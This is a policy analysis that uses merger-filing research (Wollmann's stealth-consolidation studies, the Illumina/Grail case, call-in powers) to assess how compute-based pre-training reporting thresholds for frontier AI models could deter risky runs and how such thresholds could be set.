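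The method assumes that nothing else happened in 2001 to make small companies buy their rivals. The collapse of the dot-com boom is an obvious alternative explanation, since software accounted for about a tenth of the newly exempt deals between rivals. But the estimate barely changed when Wollmann removed software from the sample, or when he removed every deal above $150 million in case very large mergers made a poor comparison. The 2000 law also raised filing fees for larger deals, but by too little to matter to the companies. Congress did not change Section 7 of the Clayton Act, so a merger that was illegal in 2000 was still illegal in 2002, but the government no longer received notice of many such mergers.

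The 2019 study had a large gap, because it could classify only deals with a published price, and about 60% of American deals have none. In the follow-up, Wollmann examined 73,685 deals without a published price. Mergers between rivals and other mergers rose and fell together until 2001, then rivals pulled ahead, by even more than they had among deals with known prices. (Some buyers seem to have withheld the price so that officials would not notice the deal.)

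### Deterrence

The agencies had been blocking far fewer than 324 small mergers a year. They blocked about 13 mergers of all sizes in an average year before the change and 9 afterward. Including settlements, they took 825 formal actions between 1994 and 2011, or about 46 a year. Even if every one of those actions had been aimed at a small merger between rivals, and the agencies had stopped acting entirely in 2001, that would explain only about one in seven of the extra deals. Wollmann concludes that companies had not previously attempted the rest because they expected to lose.

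A simple model of the buyer's decision helps here. Let G be the company's gain if the deal closes, C the cost of attempting it, and p the chance that the government stops it. The company goes ahead if

(1 − p) × G > C

Suppose that buying a competitor would bring in $10 million and that the attempt would cost $1 million in fees, lawyers and lost time. If the government has a 95% chance of blocking the deal, the expected gain is $500,000, less than the cost of trying, so the company drops the idea. If the deal becomes exempt and that chance falls by nine-tenths, to 9.5%, the expected gain is about $9 million and the company goes ahead. When the company drops the idea, officials spend nothing on the deal and have no case to show for their work.

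The chance of being stopped, p, is the chance that officials learn of the deal in time multiplied by the chance that they would stop it if they knew. Merger filing raises the first, while Section 7, the courts and the agencies' record of winning determine the second. If either is zero, p is zero and the company has no reason to fear being stopped.

Avoiding the filing itself cannot be the whole explanation. Companies buying unrelated businesses also escaped the form, the $45,000 fee and the 30-day wait, yet those deals did not rise in step with mergers between rivals. But a merger between rivals is also more likely to bring a long investigation, even if it turns out to be harmless, and some companies may have been avoiding that. We cannot tell from the 2001 figures alone whether companies feared that their mergers would be blocked or feared the expense of getting them cleared.

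### Did the extra mergers do any harm?

In *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) accepted that the new threshold had increased mergers but argued that nobody had shown the increase to be harmful, and that some of the deals might have made companies more efficient. Wollmann had similarly warned in his paper that his findings did not on their own favor one threshold over another.

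Stapp also objected to the use of industry codes to identify rivals. A four-digit code can cover a national industry whose companies may compete only within a town. He cites a study of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s and 1980. In 52 of them, the industry was at least a hundred times the size of the affected market. Many of the companies Wollmann counted as rivals were probably not competing with each other. This makes it hard to say how many of the 324 extra deals removed a real competitor, but it doesn't explain why the increase appeared when and where the filing duty disappeared.

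Finally, he objects that blocked mergers were too rare, before and after 2001, to reveal any change in enforcement. That is true, but blocked mergers should also be rare if deterrence works, so their number is weak evidence for either side.

In a 2025 article in the *International Journal of Industrial Organization*, the economists John Mayo and Robert Press examine whether the higher threshold led companies to choose deals below it to avoid scrutiny, according to the Georgetown Center for Business and Public Policy's *Mayo and Press Article on “Stealth Consolidation” Published in IJIO*. The answer affects how to read the figure of 324, because a company that chose a small rival in place of a large one would add a deal to the newly exempt group and remove one from the comparison group. Wollmann's formula would count that switch twice, although the total number of mergers had not changed.

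### The dialysis study

In *How to Get Away with Merger*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Wollmann studies whether unreported mergers do harm in kidney dialysis, an industry he chose because it has well-defined local markets and a good measure of quality. Patients need dialysis several times a week, so they use a facility close to home. The industry is worth about $100 billion, but a local market may consist of two facilities worth $3 million to $5 million each. For most of the period he studied, a company could buy a chain of a dozen or more facilities without telling the FTC.

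About 4,000 facilities changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only about half of those changes. The FTC prevented about 300, usually by making the buyer sell particular facilities as a condition of allowing a larger deal.

Wollmann estimated how much each purchase would concentrate its local market using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares. In a market with ten equal companies, a merger between two of them adds 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points. With three equal companies it adds about 2,200, and with two it adds 5,000 and leaves a monopoly.

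Among reported purchases, the FTC almost never intervened when the purchase barely affected market concentration, but it forced a sale in close to 90% of the cases that would have produced the most concentrated markets. Among exempt purchases, it forced almost no sales, even when the buyer was acquiring its only local competitor. With other factors held equal, exemption reduced the chance of enforcement by about 90%.

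Patients did worse after exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration. Medicare, the federal health program, sets most dialysis prices, so facilities compete for patients mainly on quality. Wollmann followed facilities before and after each purchase, adjusting for how ill their patients were. Results were steady before these purchases, which makes it less likely that buyers were choosing facilities already in decline. Afterward, survival fell 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share of patients hospitalized rose 4 points from 64%.

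An earlier study by David Cutler, Leemore Dafny and Christopher Ody looked at mergers between national dialysis chains and found no link between predicted concentration and quality. This can be reconciled with Wollmann's findings because those mergers were large enough to report. If the FTC had already removed the harmful parts, the rest should have done little damage.

Wollmann also modeled what would have happened if companies had been required to report every dialysis purchase in those years. He assumed that the FTC would have treated the exempt purchases as it treated similar reported ones. The estimated benefit was about $2.1 billion, mostly from the value of longer lives, and the extra cost to the agency was $10 million. The cost was low partly because companies would not have attempted most harmful purchases once they expected the FTC to object.

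The ratio of more than 200 to 1 leaves out what companies would spend on filing. If reporting each of the roughly 2,000 exempt changes had cost an illustrative $100,000, the total would be $200 million, and the benefit would still be ten times as large. It is harder to know how far the result applies outside dialysis, because few industries have fixed prices, captive local customers and a direct effect on survival. Wollmann expects similar results elsewhere, but in an industry where small purchases seldom remove a competitor, universal reporting would produce many more filings and prevent very little harm.

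### Exempt mergers and innovation

In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (*Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*), Aggarwal and Baxamusa looked for harm across the economy, studying mergers between publicly traded companies from 1998 to 2019. The companies in these mergers cannot easily set an artificially low price to escape filing, because the target has a visible market price and its shareholders must approve the sale.

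They compared exempt and reportable deals in three ways. The first comparison included all deals within $50 million of the threshold. The second used the 2001 change, as Wollmann had. They limited the third to deals within $10 million of the threshold, reasoning that companies just below it should closely resemble companies just above it. In all three comparisons, the combined company spent less on research and equipment and produced fewer patents after an exempt merger than after a reportable one, and its market became more concentrated.

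After exempt mergers, the merged company's competitors also cut research and investment, and their share prices rose more when such a merger was announced. Weaker competition explains both facts better than efficiency does. A merged company might save money by cutting research because it no longer needs two teams working on the same product, but that would not explain why its competitors cut research too. And if the merger had created a more efficient opponent, the competitors' share prices should have fallen.

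These results complicate the account of deterrence. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found no cluster of public deals just below the threshold and no sign that companies avoided deals just above it. Companies seem to have made the reportable deals anyway and behaved better afterward. Aggarwal and Baxamusa suggest that a filing draws the agencies' attention to a company, so officials are more likely to watch its later conduct and its next purchase. To test this, they compared exempt mergers that a company made before a reportable one with those it made afterward. The cuts in investment and innovation were larger for the earlier mergers. The test isn't conclusive, because companies at different stages of growth may buy different kinds of target, but it raises the possibility that reporting affects companies even when officials leave the reported deal alone.

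### What deterrence costs

A filing duty can also discourage useful deals. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that often opposes broader merger rules, made this argument to the FTC and the Justice Department in 2026. Officials never see the deals that companies abandon because of the expense of filing, and a fixed expense burdens small companies most. ICLE points out that the agencies challenged only 34 of the 2,031 deals reported in fiscal year 2024, or 1.7%, so almost all the companies that filed were planning deals that did not worry the agencies.

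Successful deterrence would also produce a low rate of challenge. If companies drop their worst deals, the ones they report will be mostly harmless. We therefore can't tell from the 1.7% figure whether the other 98.3% of filings were wasted effort or whether the duty to file kept worse deals away.

ICLE has a stronger case about the contents of the form. According to Wollmann's website, when the FTC adopted its longer form in 2024, it cited his finding that enforcement falls by about 90% without premerger review. But that figure compares deals the government heard about with deals it didn't, so it provides little evidence on whether a longer form would catch more than a short one. ICLE notes that the agencies had not identified any harmful deal that the old form missed and the new one would have caught. The Texas court that struck down the new form found that the agencies had not shown that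 its benefits outweighed its costs. The research supports making companies report, but it gives much less support to any particular list of questions.

### Would developers respond in the same way?

Suppose a developer expects a training run to earn $5 billion more than it costs, and a pre-training report would take $1 million of staff time. Under a notice-only rule, officials cannot stop the run, so p is zero. The developer files the report and trains the model it would have trained anyway. The report gives officials information that may help them prepare, but it does not deter the run.

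To deter firms, officials need to know about a training run and have the power to stop it, but current rules and proposals each provide only part of this. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, officials are told about a run but cannot stop it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give them that power, but they might not learn of the run in time to use it, just as the FTC may not learn of a dialysis purchase that is exempt from filing. They would also struggle to show that a model that did not yet exist posed the imminent catastrophic risk the bill requires.

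Control over release could provide some indirect deterrence, because most developers train models to sell them. A developer might change its plans before spending the money if it thought that the Commission would keep the finished model off the European market, or that an American regulator would refuse to approve it. An early report would strengthen this effect if officials could raise concerns while the plans were still easy to change. Control over release would do little about a model meant only for internal use, unless the regulator controlled internal use too.

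The developer would also need to predict how officials would respond. A dialysis company can work out from patient numbers how far a purchase will concentrate the market, and it can see from past cases how the FTC is likely to respond. No law yet defines an unacceptable training run, so a developer would have much less to go on. If developers cannot tell which runs officials would oppose, the threat of refusal will not discourage dangerous runs any more than harmless ones. Cautious companies may give up harmless runs, while bolder companies go ahead despite the risk of refusal.

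The behavior that Aggarwal and Baxamusa describe suggests that notice-only rules might have a more modest benefit. A developer that must describe its security to officials has a reason to look at it first, and may fix an embarrassing weakness before filing. It may also be more careful during the run if it knows that officials have its promises in writing. But merging companies that file have more to fear than embarrassment, because officials who remember them can still investigate them, sue to undo their merger or oppose their next one. A report to an agency with no such powers would have a weaker effect, and nobody has measured how much weaker.

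Governments would struggle to measure how a notification rule changed AI developers' behavior. Wollmann could detect 324 extra deals a year because he had tens of thousands of mergers and a large comparison group. With so few frontier runs each year, a single canceled project could look like a trend. Officials would learn more from the companies' own planning documents, which might show that a developer had delayed a run, improved its security or dropped a training method because it expected questions.

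Adding a power to refuse training runs would also give developers a stronger reason to avoid the duty to report. Under a notice-only rule, a developer has little to gain by hiding a run, apart from protecting commercial secrets. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes research that found merging companies already respond to this incentive by arranging some deals to stay below the filing threshold. The stronger the power behind a pre-training report, the more it matters where lawmakers set the threshold and how hard it is to evade.

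## Which training runs should have to be reported?

Training compute is the most practical trigger for a pre-training report because a developer can estimate it before the run starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, and any fixed figure soon goes out of date. Merger filing thresholds based on prices and sales have had similar problems. Experience with them favors a clear compute threshold that officials can adjust, a lower one for the biggest developers, and a narrow power to require reports on runs below both.

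### Price, sales and successive purchases

A merger reporting threshold has to use facts that companies know before they close a deal. They don't yet know whether the deal will harm competition, which the review is meant to determine. Governments therefore use substitutes, mostly the deal's price and the companies' sales, and each misses some deals that officials would want to see.

| Test | Main figures | Deals it can leave out |
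|---|---|---|
| Price, plus the companies' size for mid-sized deals (United States) | $133.9 million; size stops mattering above $535.5 million | Cheap purchases that remove the only local competitor |
| Sales (EU) | Combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and EU sales above €250 million for at least two of the companies | Purchases of valuable companies with few or no sales |
| Price, added to a sales test (Germany, Austria) | €400 million in Germany, €200 million in Austria | Cheaper startups, and those with little activity in the country |
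| Sales added up over three years (Australia) | A$50 million in total, or A$10 million for the largest buyers | Purchases spread over a longer period or across different lines of business |
| Call-in power (nine EU countries) | Varies; some countries set no minimum | Deals the authority never hears about |

The American threshold follows gross national product, so it fell from $94 million to $92 million in 2021, after the pandemic recession. The EU's €5 billion threshold has not changed since its merger rules took effect in 1990, so inflation has gradually made more deals reportable.

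The EU test is easy to apply because companies can read their sales from their accounts, but it works badly for young technology companies. When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, WhatsApp's sales were too small to meet the EU test. The European Commission reviewed the deal only because it was reportable in three member states and Facebook asked for a single review instead. Germany and Austria added their price tests in 2017 to cover deals like this one.

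Since January 1, 2026, Australia has normally required approval for a deal if the buyer and target together have Australian sales of at least A$200 million and either the target has sales of at least A$50 million or the worldwide price is at least A$250 million. If the buyer alone has A$500 million in sales, the threshold for the target's sales drops to A$10 million.

Australia also adds up a buyer's purchases of similar businesses over three years. Suppose a company with sales of A$300 million buys five clinics, one after another, each with sales of A$12 million. The first four total A$48 million, which is below the A$50 million threshold. The fifth brings the total to A$60 million, so the company must notify. The dialysis chains that Wollmann studied grew through such small purchases.

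### Illumina and Grail

In September 2020 Illumina, an American company that makes gene-sequencing equipment, announced a plan to buy Grail, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. The price was $8 billion, according to *Illumina/GRAIL* (2024) by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Illumina. In the United States a price that high requires a filing whatever the target's sales. But Grail had no sales anywhere, so the deal fell below the thresholds of the EU and every member state.

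The Commission received a complaint and looked for another way to review the deal. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets national authorities refer a merger to the Commission, and the Commission invited them to refer this one. France sent a request, and Greece, Belgium, Norway, Iceland and the Netherlands joined it. None of these countries could have reviewed the deal under its own law.

A lower EU court accepted this approach in 2022, but the EU's highest court rejected it on September 3, 2024, and annulled the Commission's decisions to take the case. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) explains that companies must be able to work out easily whether they have to file, and with which authority. The court denied that the regulation contained a general "corrective mechanism" for important deals that the thresholds missed. According to Cleary Gottlieb, it also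 noted that the regulation has its own procedure for revising the thresholds. McDermott's *Illumina/GRAIL* adds that the court also suggested that member states could lower their own thresholds.

The ruling came too late to save the deal. Illumina had closed it in 2021 without waiting for the Commission, which later prohibited the merger and ordered the companies to separate. Wilson Sonsini's *Illumina/Grail* notes that Illumina divested Grail in June 2024, less than three months before it won.

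Without deciding whether the purchase would have harmed competition, the judges ruled that an authority cannot give itself the power to review small deals when the legislature has set a threshold. An AI regulator would probably meet the same objection if the law set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and the regulator demanded a report on a run of 6 × 10²⁵ because the run looked worrying. Lawmakers who want officials to be able to demand such reports need to write that power into the statute.

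Several European countries have done this for mergers by giving their authorities call-in powers. Until 2021 only Sweden, Lithuania and Norway had them, according to Financier Worldwide's *Merger control and the rise of national call-in powers in the EU*. By June 2026 nine EU members had adopted them and twelve more were reportedly considering them, according to Clifford Chance's *ECN issues joint statement on the implementation of merger call-in mechanisms* (2026).

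Companies get more warning under some of these powers than others. In Ireland and Lithuania, the authority can call in a deal based only on a possible or likely effect on competition. Six other countries, including Italy and Denmark, also require the deal to pass a reduced sales or market-share test, according to Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail*. Denmark's authority can call in a deal only if the companies have combined Danish sales of at least 50 million kroner and the merger risks significantly impeding competition, according to Chambers' *Small fish, tight net*.

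Even with these conditions, companies complain that they cannot predict when an authority will act. Wolters Kluwer's *Predictably Uncertain* lists called-in deals in wood processing, building maintenance and classified advertising. The best-known case involved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software manages AI chips. Run:ai had no activity or revenue in Italy, but the Italian authority called in the deal and referred it to the Commission. The Commission approved the purchase, but Nvidia still sued, arguing that the referral broke the rule from the Grail case.

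The EU's General Court had not ruled in the Nvidia case by June 2026. Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*, reports an Irish official's worry that without such referrals, several national authorities would review the same deal at different times. The dispute is large given how little the powers have been used. Lithuania called in five deals in two decades, and Mondaq's *Driving uncertainty* counts Nvidia's as the only deal to reach the Commission by this route.

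### Calculating compute before the run

A compute threshold meets the Court of Justice's demand for predictability fairly well. The rule of thumb for estimating compute multiplies by six because each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each token the model reads, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. With N parameters, D tokens and total compute C, the rule is

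C = 6ND

Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just under 10²⁶, so the developer would not have to report under the usual American threshold. If the developer added 2 trillion tokens, the total would rise to about 1.01 × 10²⁶ and the run would have to be reported. This 5% increase in data would hardly change what the model can do, but every threshold treats some nearly identical cases differently. The merger threshold does this with deals priced at $133 million and $134 million, although the larger deal is no worse for competition.

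The developer can check the result against its hardware plans by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed it expects to achieve and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would carry out about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations if they ran at 40% of that speed for 60 days.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N in the formula should count only the parameters in use. The formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning well, because the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. A developer may decide how long to continue reinforcement learning only after seeing early results, so it can predict the compute for the first stage of training much better than the total.

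Both the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 count later training toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a run of 9 × 10²⁵ followed by reinforcement learning of 2 × 10²⁵ would cross it months after the run began. California's definition of a frontier developer, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, covers a developer that "intends to use" that much compute. The requirement to report before training should likewise depend on the total compute planned, including later training. A developer that expands its plan past the threshold should have to report before it continues. Developers could still exploit some gaps, which a later section examines.

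### What compute leaves out

More compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more harm. But compute is only loosely related to capability, because developers differ in the quality of their data and training. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

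A small model can also be dangerous if it is good at one dangerous thing. President Biden's 2023 order accounted for this by setting a lower threshold for biological models. A compute threshold also doesn't account for whether the developer can prevent theft of its model or plans to give the model access to the developer's own computer systems.

These weaknesses matter less when compute is only a first filter. The price Illumina agreed to pay for Grail showed that it expected a company with no sales to become very valuable. That was a good reason to ask whether Illumina would use Grail to disadvantage other makers of cancer tests, although nobody could tell that from the price. A developer that commits tens of thousands of chips to a training run for months likewise expects something important from it.

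### How many models would cross the threshold?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models developers would release above different compute thresholds. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated how much would go to training, and divided it among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 were 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The table gives their middle estimates as running totals.

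| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 2 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 10 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 27 |

When Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell inside its 90% intervals. But they had based the method's assumptions on data from the same years, which makes this result weaker evidence. They also warn that their middle estimates are probably too low, because the database they used leaves out less prominent models.

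In mid-2025, the research institute Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that might have crossed that threshold. This fits the forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of that year. The count above 10²⁶ was much less certain. Epoch AI listed only two models, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

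Outsiders can no longer check these forecasts well. Many developers have stopped publishing their compute, and Epoch AI estimates some of the missing figures from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With that much error, a model estimated at 7 × 10²⁵ could easily be above or below 10²⁶. A reporting duty would give officials a better count than anyone outside the companies has now.

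The number of new models each year matters more to officials than the total. The differences between the middle estimates suggest about 17 new models above 10²⁶ in 2026 and 34 in 2028. A pre-training rule would also cover failed runs and models that never leave the company, which the forecasts exclude. Even several times as many reports would be far fewer than the 2,031 deals that American companies reported in fiscal year 2024.

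The forecasts are a bigger problem for a threshold meant to identify exceptional models. Europe's figure of 10²⁵ applied to a few models when it was set in 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 observers expected tens more to cross it within months.

### Reasons to raise it and reasons to lower it

When lawmakers fix a merger filing threshold in dollars, they know it will cover smaller and smaller deals until someone raises it, because inflation makes the same company cost more every year. This happened with the original American threshold until Congress raised it in 2000.

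A compute threshold can become outdated even though, unlike a dollar threshold, it isn't eroded by inflation. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, ordinary models exceed a threshold that once marked the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. However, developers also find better training methods, so a run below the threshold can produce a model as capable as one that used to need far more compute. That is a reason to lower it.

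A compute threshold for reporting can quickly become too high to catch the abilities it was meant to catch and too low to single out the largest runs. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that growth continues and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. In two years, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the largest run would grow from 5 × 10²⁶ to more than 10²⁸. A threshold meant to track the ability would have to fall to about a ninth of its present level, while one meant to track the largest runs would have to rise 25-fold.

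Lawmakers have to decide what the reports are for. If they mainly want warning of new abilities, they should require reports only for the largest runs. If they want to make sure that every model able to help build a biological weapon is secure, they should require reports for any run that could produce such a model, even as the number of reports grows. Pre-training reports are better suited to giving warning, because officials can study a widespread ability in existing models. But if a particular danger turned out to need little compute, lawmakers would have good reason to lower the reporting threshold, at least for models of that type.

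The July text of the FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security only "increase", not lower, the compute threshold and the revenue and spending amounts that define the larger tiers. The Under Secretary would have to review the figures at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after it became final.

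A power only to raise thresholds makes sense for amounts of money, because inflation pushes them up, but it makes much less sense for compute. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the compute threshold. An official who concluded from the evidence that training runs of 5 × 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous could publish the finding but would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover them.

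Companies can fairly argue for the restriction because a regulator free to lower the threshold could bring in hundreds of startups that Congress never meant to cover. Congress could limit that risk by setting a floor, such as 10²⁵, and requiring the same 180 days' notice for decreases as for increases.

The European Commission can raise or lower its AI threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed it to raise the figure to ease the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also support a revision. The Commission had not committed to one by April 2026, which shows that officials may leave a threshold unchanged even when they have the power to adjust it. An automatic yearly adjustment, like the one for American merger thresholds, would avoid that problem.

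### A threshold relative to the largest run

The adjustment would be automatic if the rule required a report for any run that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models in a typical year, with little change from 2025 to 2028. A lower threshold would cover 20 to 24, and a higher one 6 to 8. A regulator could hire staff for that workload without expecting it to double.

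At present this rule would be stricter than the American laws. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. The developer in the earlier example would therefore have to report its run of 9.6 × 10²⁵. If someone completed a run five times the size of Grok 4's, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶. The same developer could then repeat its run the next year without reporting it, although the model would be no safer.

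A relative rule also depends on information that companies keep secret. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and at the usual rate of growth someone should have done a larger training run long before September 2026. Either the largest runs stopped growing or developers stopped disclosing their size. Developers could not comply with a rule that depended on a competitor's secret, so the regulator would have to announce a fixed figure each year, based on the reports it received. It would also have to round that figure, or anyone could multiply it by ten to learn the size of the largest run.

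### Spending, and a lower threshold for the biggest developers

Lawmakers could instead look at how much a developer spends. Spending appears in company accounts, reflects experiments as well as the final run, and changes less from month to month than any one project. It says little about which of a large company's many runs deserve a report, however, so a rule about runs would still need a compute figure. (The broader argument for regulating companies rather than models comes later.)

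Training compute and developer spending work better together as reporting thresholds, as deal price and company size do in American merger law. An AI law could require all developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and only those that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years, the figure in the FRONTIER Act's second tier, to report runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The April 2025 forecast implies about 15 new models a year in that range from developers of every size, so the extra work would be small.

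The combined rule would partly answer a complaint about Anthropic's draft bill. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote in October that the draft treated models above 10²⁵ as frontier models and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Under the combined rule, a startup training a model of 3 × 10²⁵ would not have to report it.

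The FRONTIER Act repeats the weakness that kept Grail below Europe's thresholds. Its second tier requires revenue above $50 million in addition to the spending test, so a startup with $5 billion from investors and no product on sale would stay in the lowest tier, however large its training run. A reporting rule should drop the revenue condition. It should also count money the company has committed to spend, because a new developer may begin an enormous run before it has spent much.

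### Expected capability

The most direct rule would require a report whenever a developer expected its model to have a dangerous ability. This would require judgment, as some merger filing tests do. Spain and Portugal, for example, require companies to file when their combined market share is high enough, so the companies must first define their market. The International Competition Network, an association of competition authorities, advises against using market share to decide who must file and recommends objective figures such as sales and assets.

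Expected capability would be harder to apply than market share, because the model does not exist yet. Two honest developers could forecast different capabilities for the same plan, and a less honest one could avoid reporting by forecasting low or not writing a forecast at all. If expected capability were the only trigger, it would place the heaviest burden on the companies that study their own risks most carefully.

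Expected capability could still be useful as a second trigger. Large developers already publish danger thresholds in their safety frameworks, such as the point at which a model could give serious help to someone building a weapon. If a company's planning papers show that it expects a run to reach one of these thresholds, the law could require it to report the run, regardless of compute. A prosecutor would have trouble proving what the company expected, but could at least compare its failure to report with the documents its executives had read.

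### Calling in runs below the threshold

A call-in power would let the regulator demand a report on a particular run that fell below every threshold. It seems well suited to AI, where a new training method could suddenly make a fairly small run important. The main obstacle is that officials have to know the run exists. Illumina announced its purchase of Grail, and someone complained to the Commission. But a developer can train a model for months without announcing it, so its competitors may not know there is anything to complain about. The regulator would need tips from employees, auditors or data center operators.

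Late notice of a training run would still be useful, because a regulator that learned of it halfway through could ask about security and testing before the model was finished. Italy's authority can call in a merger even later, up to six months after it closes, when separating the companies may already be difficult.

Lawmakers could keep this call-in power predictable by following Denmark in requiring both a minimum size and a stated reason. For example, officials could call in a run only if it used more than 10²⁴ FLOP and they had specific evidence of a catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to answer questions but would not face a penalty for failing to report earlier.

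Germany offers a narrower approach. In November 2025 its competition authority ordered Remondis, a waste-management company, to report all its future mergers in that industry, even those below the normal thresholds, the first order of its kind, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can part II*. An AI regulator with a similar power could require a developer that had hidden a run or lost control of a model to spend several years reporting all its runs above a much lower threshold. That company would know what it had to report, and other developers' duties would stay the same.

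## How do merging firms arrange deals to avoid filing?

Companies avoid merger filings by keeping a deal's official price below the threshold, or by structuring it so that the rules do not count it as a purchase by a large company. About 40% more American deals than expected fall just below the filing threshold. Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq was worth at least $17 billion but needed no filing, because Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders instead of buying the company. An American rule lets officials ignore a deal's structure if the companies chose it to avoid filing, but the government has seldom used the rule, and its past cases look quite different from Nvidia's.

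### Too many deals just below the threshold

In a study they summarized on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart examined American deals from 2001 to 2019 and found about 40% more just below the filing threshold than a smooth trend would predict. If companies ignored the threshold when they agreed on a price, the number of deals should change smoothly across it.

The bunching moved with the threshold, which changes every year, usually to a figure that isn't round. An innocent cause, such as a preference for round prices, is therefore unlikely to explain it. Deals did not bunch below the following year's threshold, which companies had no reason to avoid yet. They also did not bunch in the hotel and real estate industries, where deals are always exempt.

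The deals just below the threshold were more likely than others to combine competitors, especially in the same state and in industries with few companies. When competitors merged this way, their rivals' share prices rose. In retailing, prices also rose for products that the merged company and its rivals both sold. Kepler and colleagues found no such effects after similar deals that went through review. Some of the extra 40% may have come from companies that only wanted to save the fee and the wait, but the price increases suggest that others wanted to avoid review of mergers that would reduce competition.

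### Paying for a company outside the price

Suppose the owners of a private software company want $145 million for it, and the filing threshold is $133.9 million. The buyer offers $125 million in cash plus an earn-out, a later payment of up to $15 million if sales reach a target within three years. The buyer also gives the company's chief executive a well-paid job.

Nobody knows whether the earn-out will pay, so its value today is a matter of judgment. When a price is uncertain, the filing rules have the buyer's board estimate in good faith what the company is worth. If the board estimates $132 million, the companies do not have to file.

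The chief executive's salary is payment for future work, so it doesn't count toward the price of the company. A founder who owns much of the company may not care whether the money comes as salary or as part of the price. Keeping the chief executive also makes the earn-out more likely to pay out, because someone with a personal interest in reaching the sales target stays in charge.

Kepler and colleagues found that deals just below the threshold more often included earn-outs and jobs for the target's chief executive. Buyers also more often paid entirely in cash, extended the insurance that protects the target's directors against lawsuits, and agreed not to claim for small breaches of the contract. Sellers benefit from each of these terms, so they can accept a lower price in return. Public companies did pay smaller premiums over the estimated value of private targets in these deals.

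These methods work best when the target is private, because a few owners can settle the terms among themselves. This may be why Aggarwal and Baxamusa found no bunching among public targets.

The FTC has measured how much such payments matter at the largest technology companies. In 2020 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to describe the acquisitions they had not reported over the previous decade. In September 2021, FTC staff presented findings on 616 deals worth at least $1 million each. More than 79% of the deals included deferred or conditional pay for founders and key employees. But adding that pay to the price would have put only nine more deals over the threshold, and adding the debts that buyers took on would have put three over.

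A much larger group, 94 deals, was already above the threshold. The companies could leave these unreported if the deals failed one of the law's other tests or qualified for an exemption. Most of the rest were small, and 65% of all the deals cost between $1 million and $25 million. For these five companies, exemptions mattered far more than how they divided up the price. The staff left hiring deals out of the 616, so the study has no evidence on this method, which AI companies later used.

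### Which drug companies stay below the threshold

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) provides better evidence about motive. It tracks more than 16,000 drug projects and compares acquisitions by whether the buyer already had a similar drug, meaning one in the same class that worked in the same way. After an acquisition, development was 23.4% less likely to continue if the buyer had a similar drug than if it did not. The paper estimates that in 5.3% to 7.4% of all acquisitions studied, the buyer wanted to shut down a future competitor.

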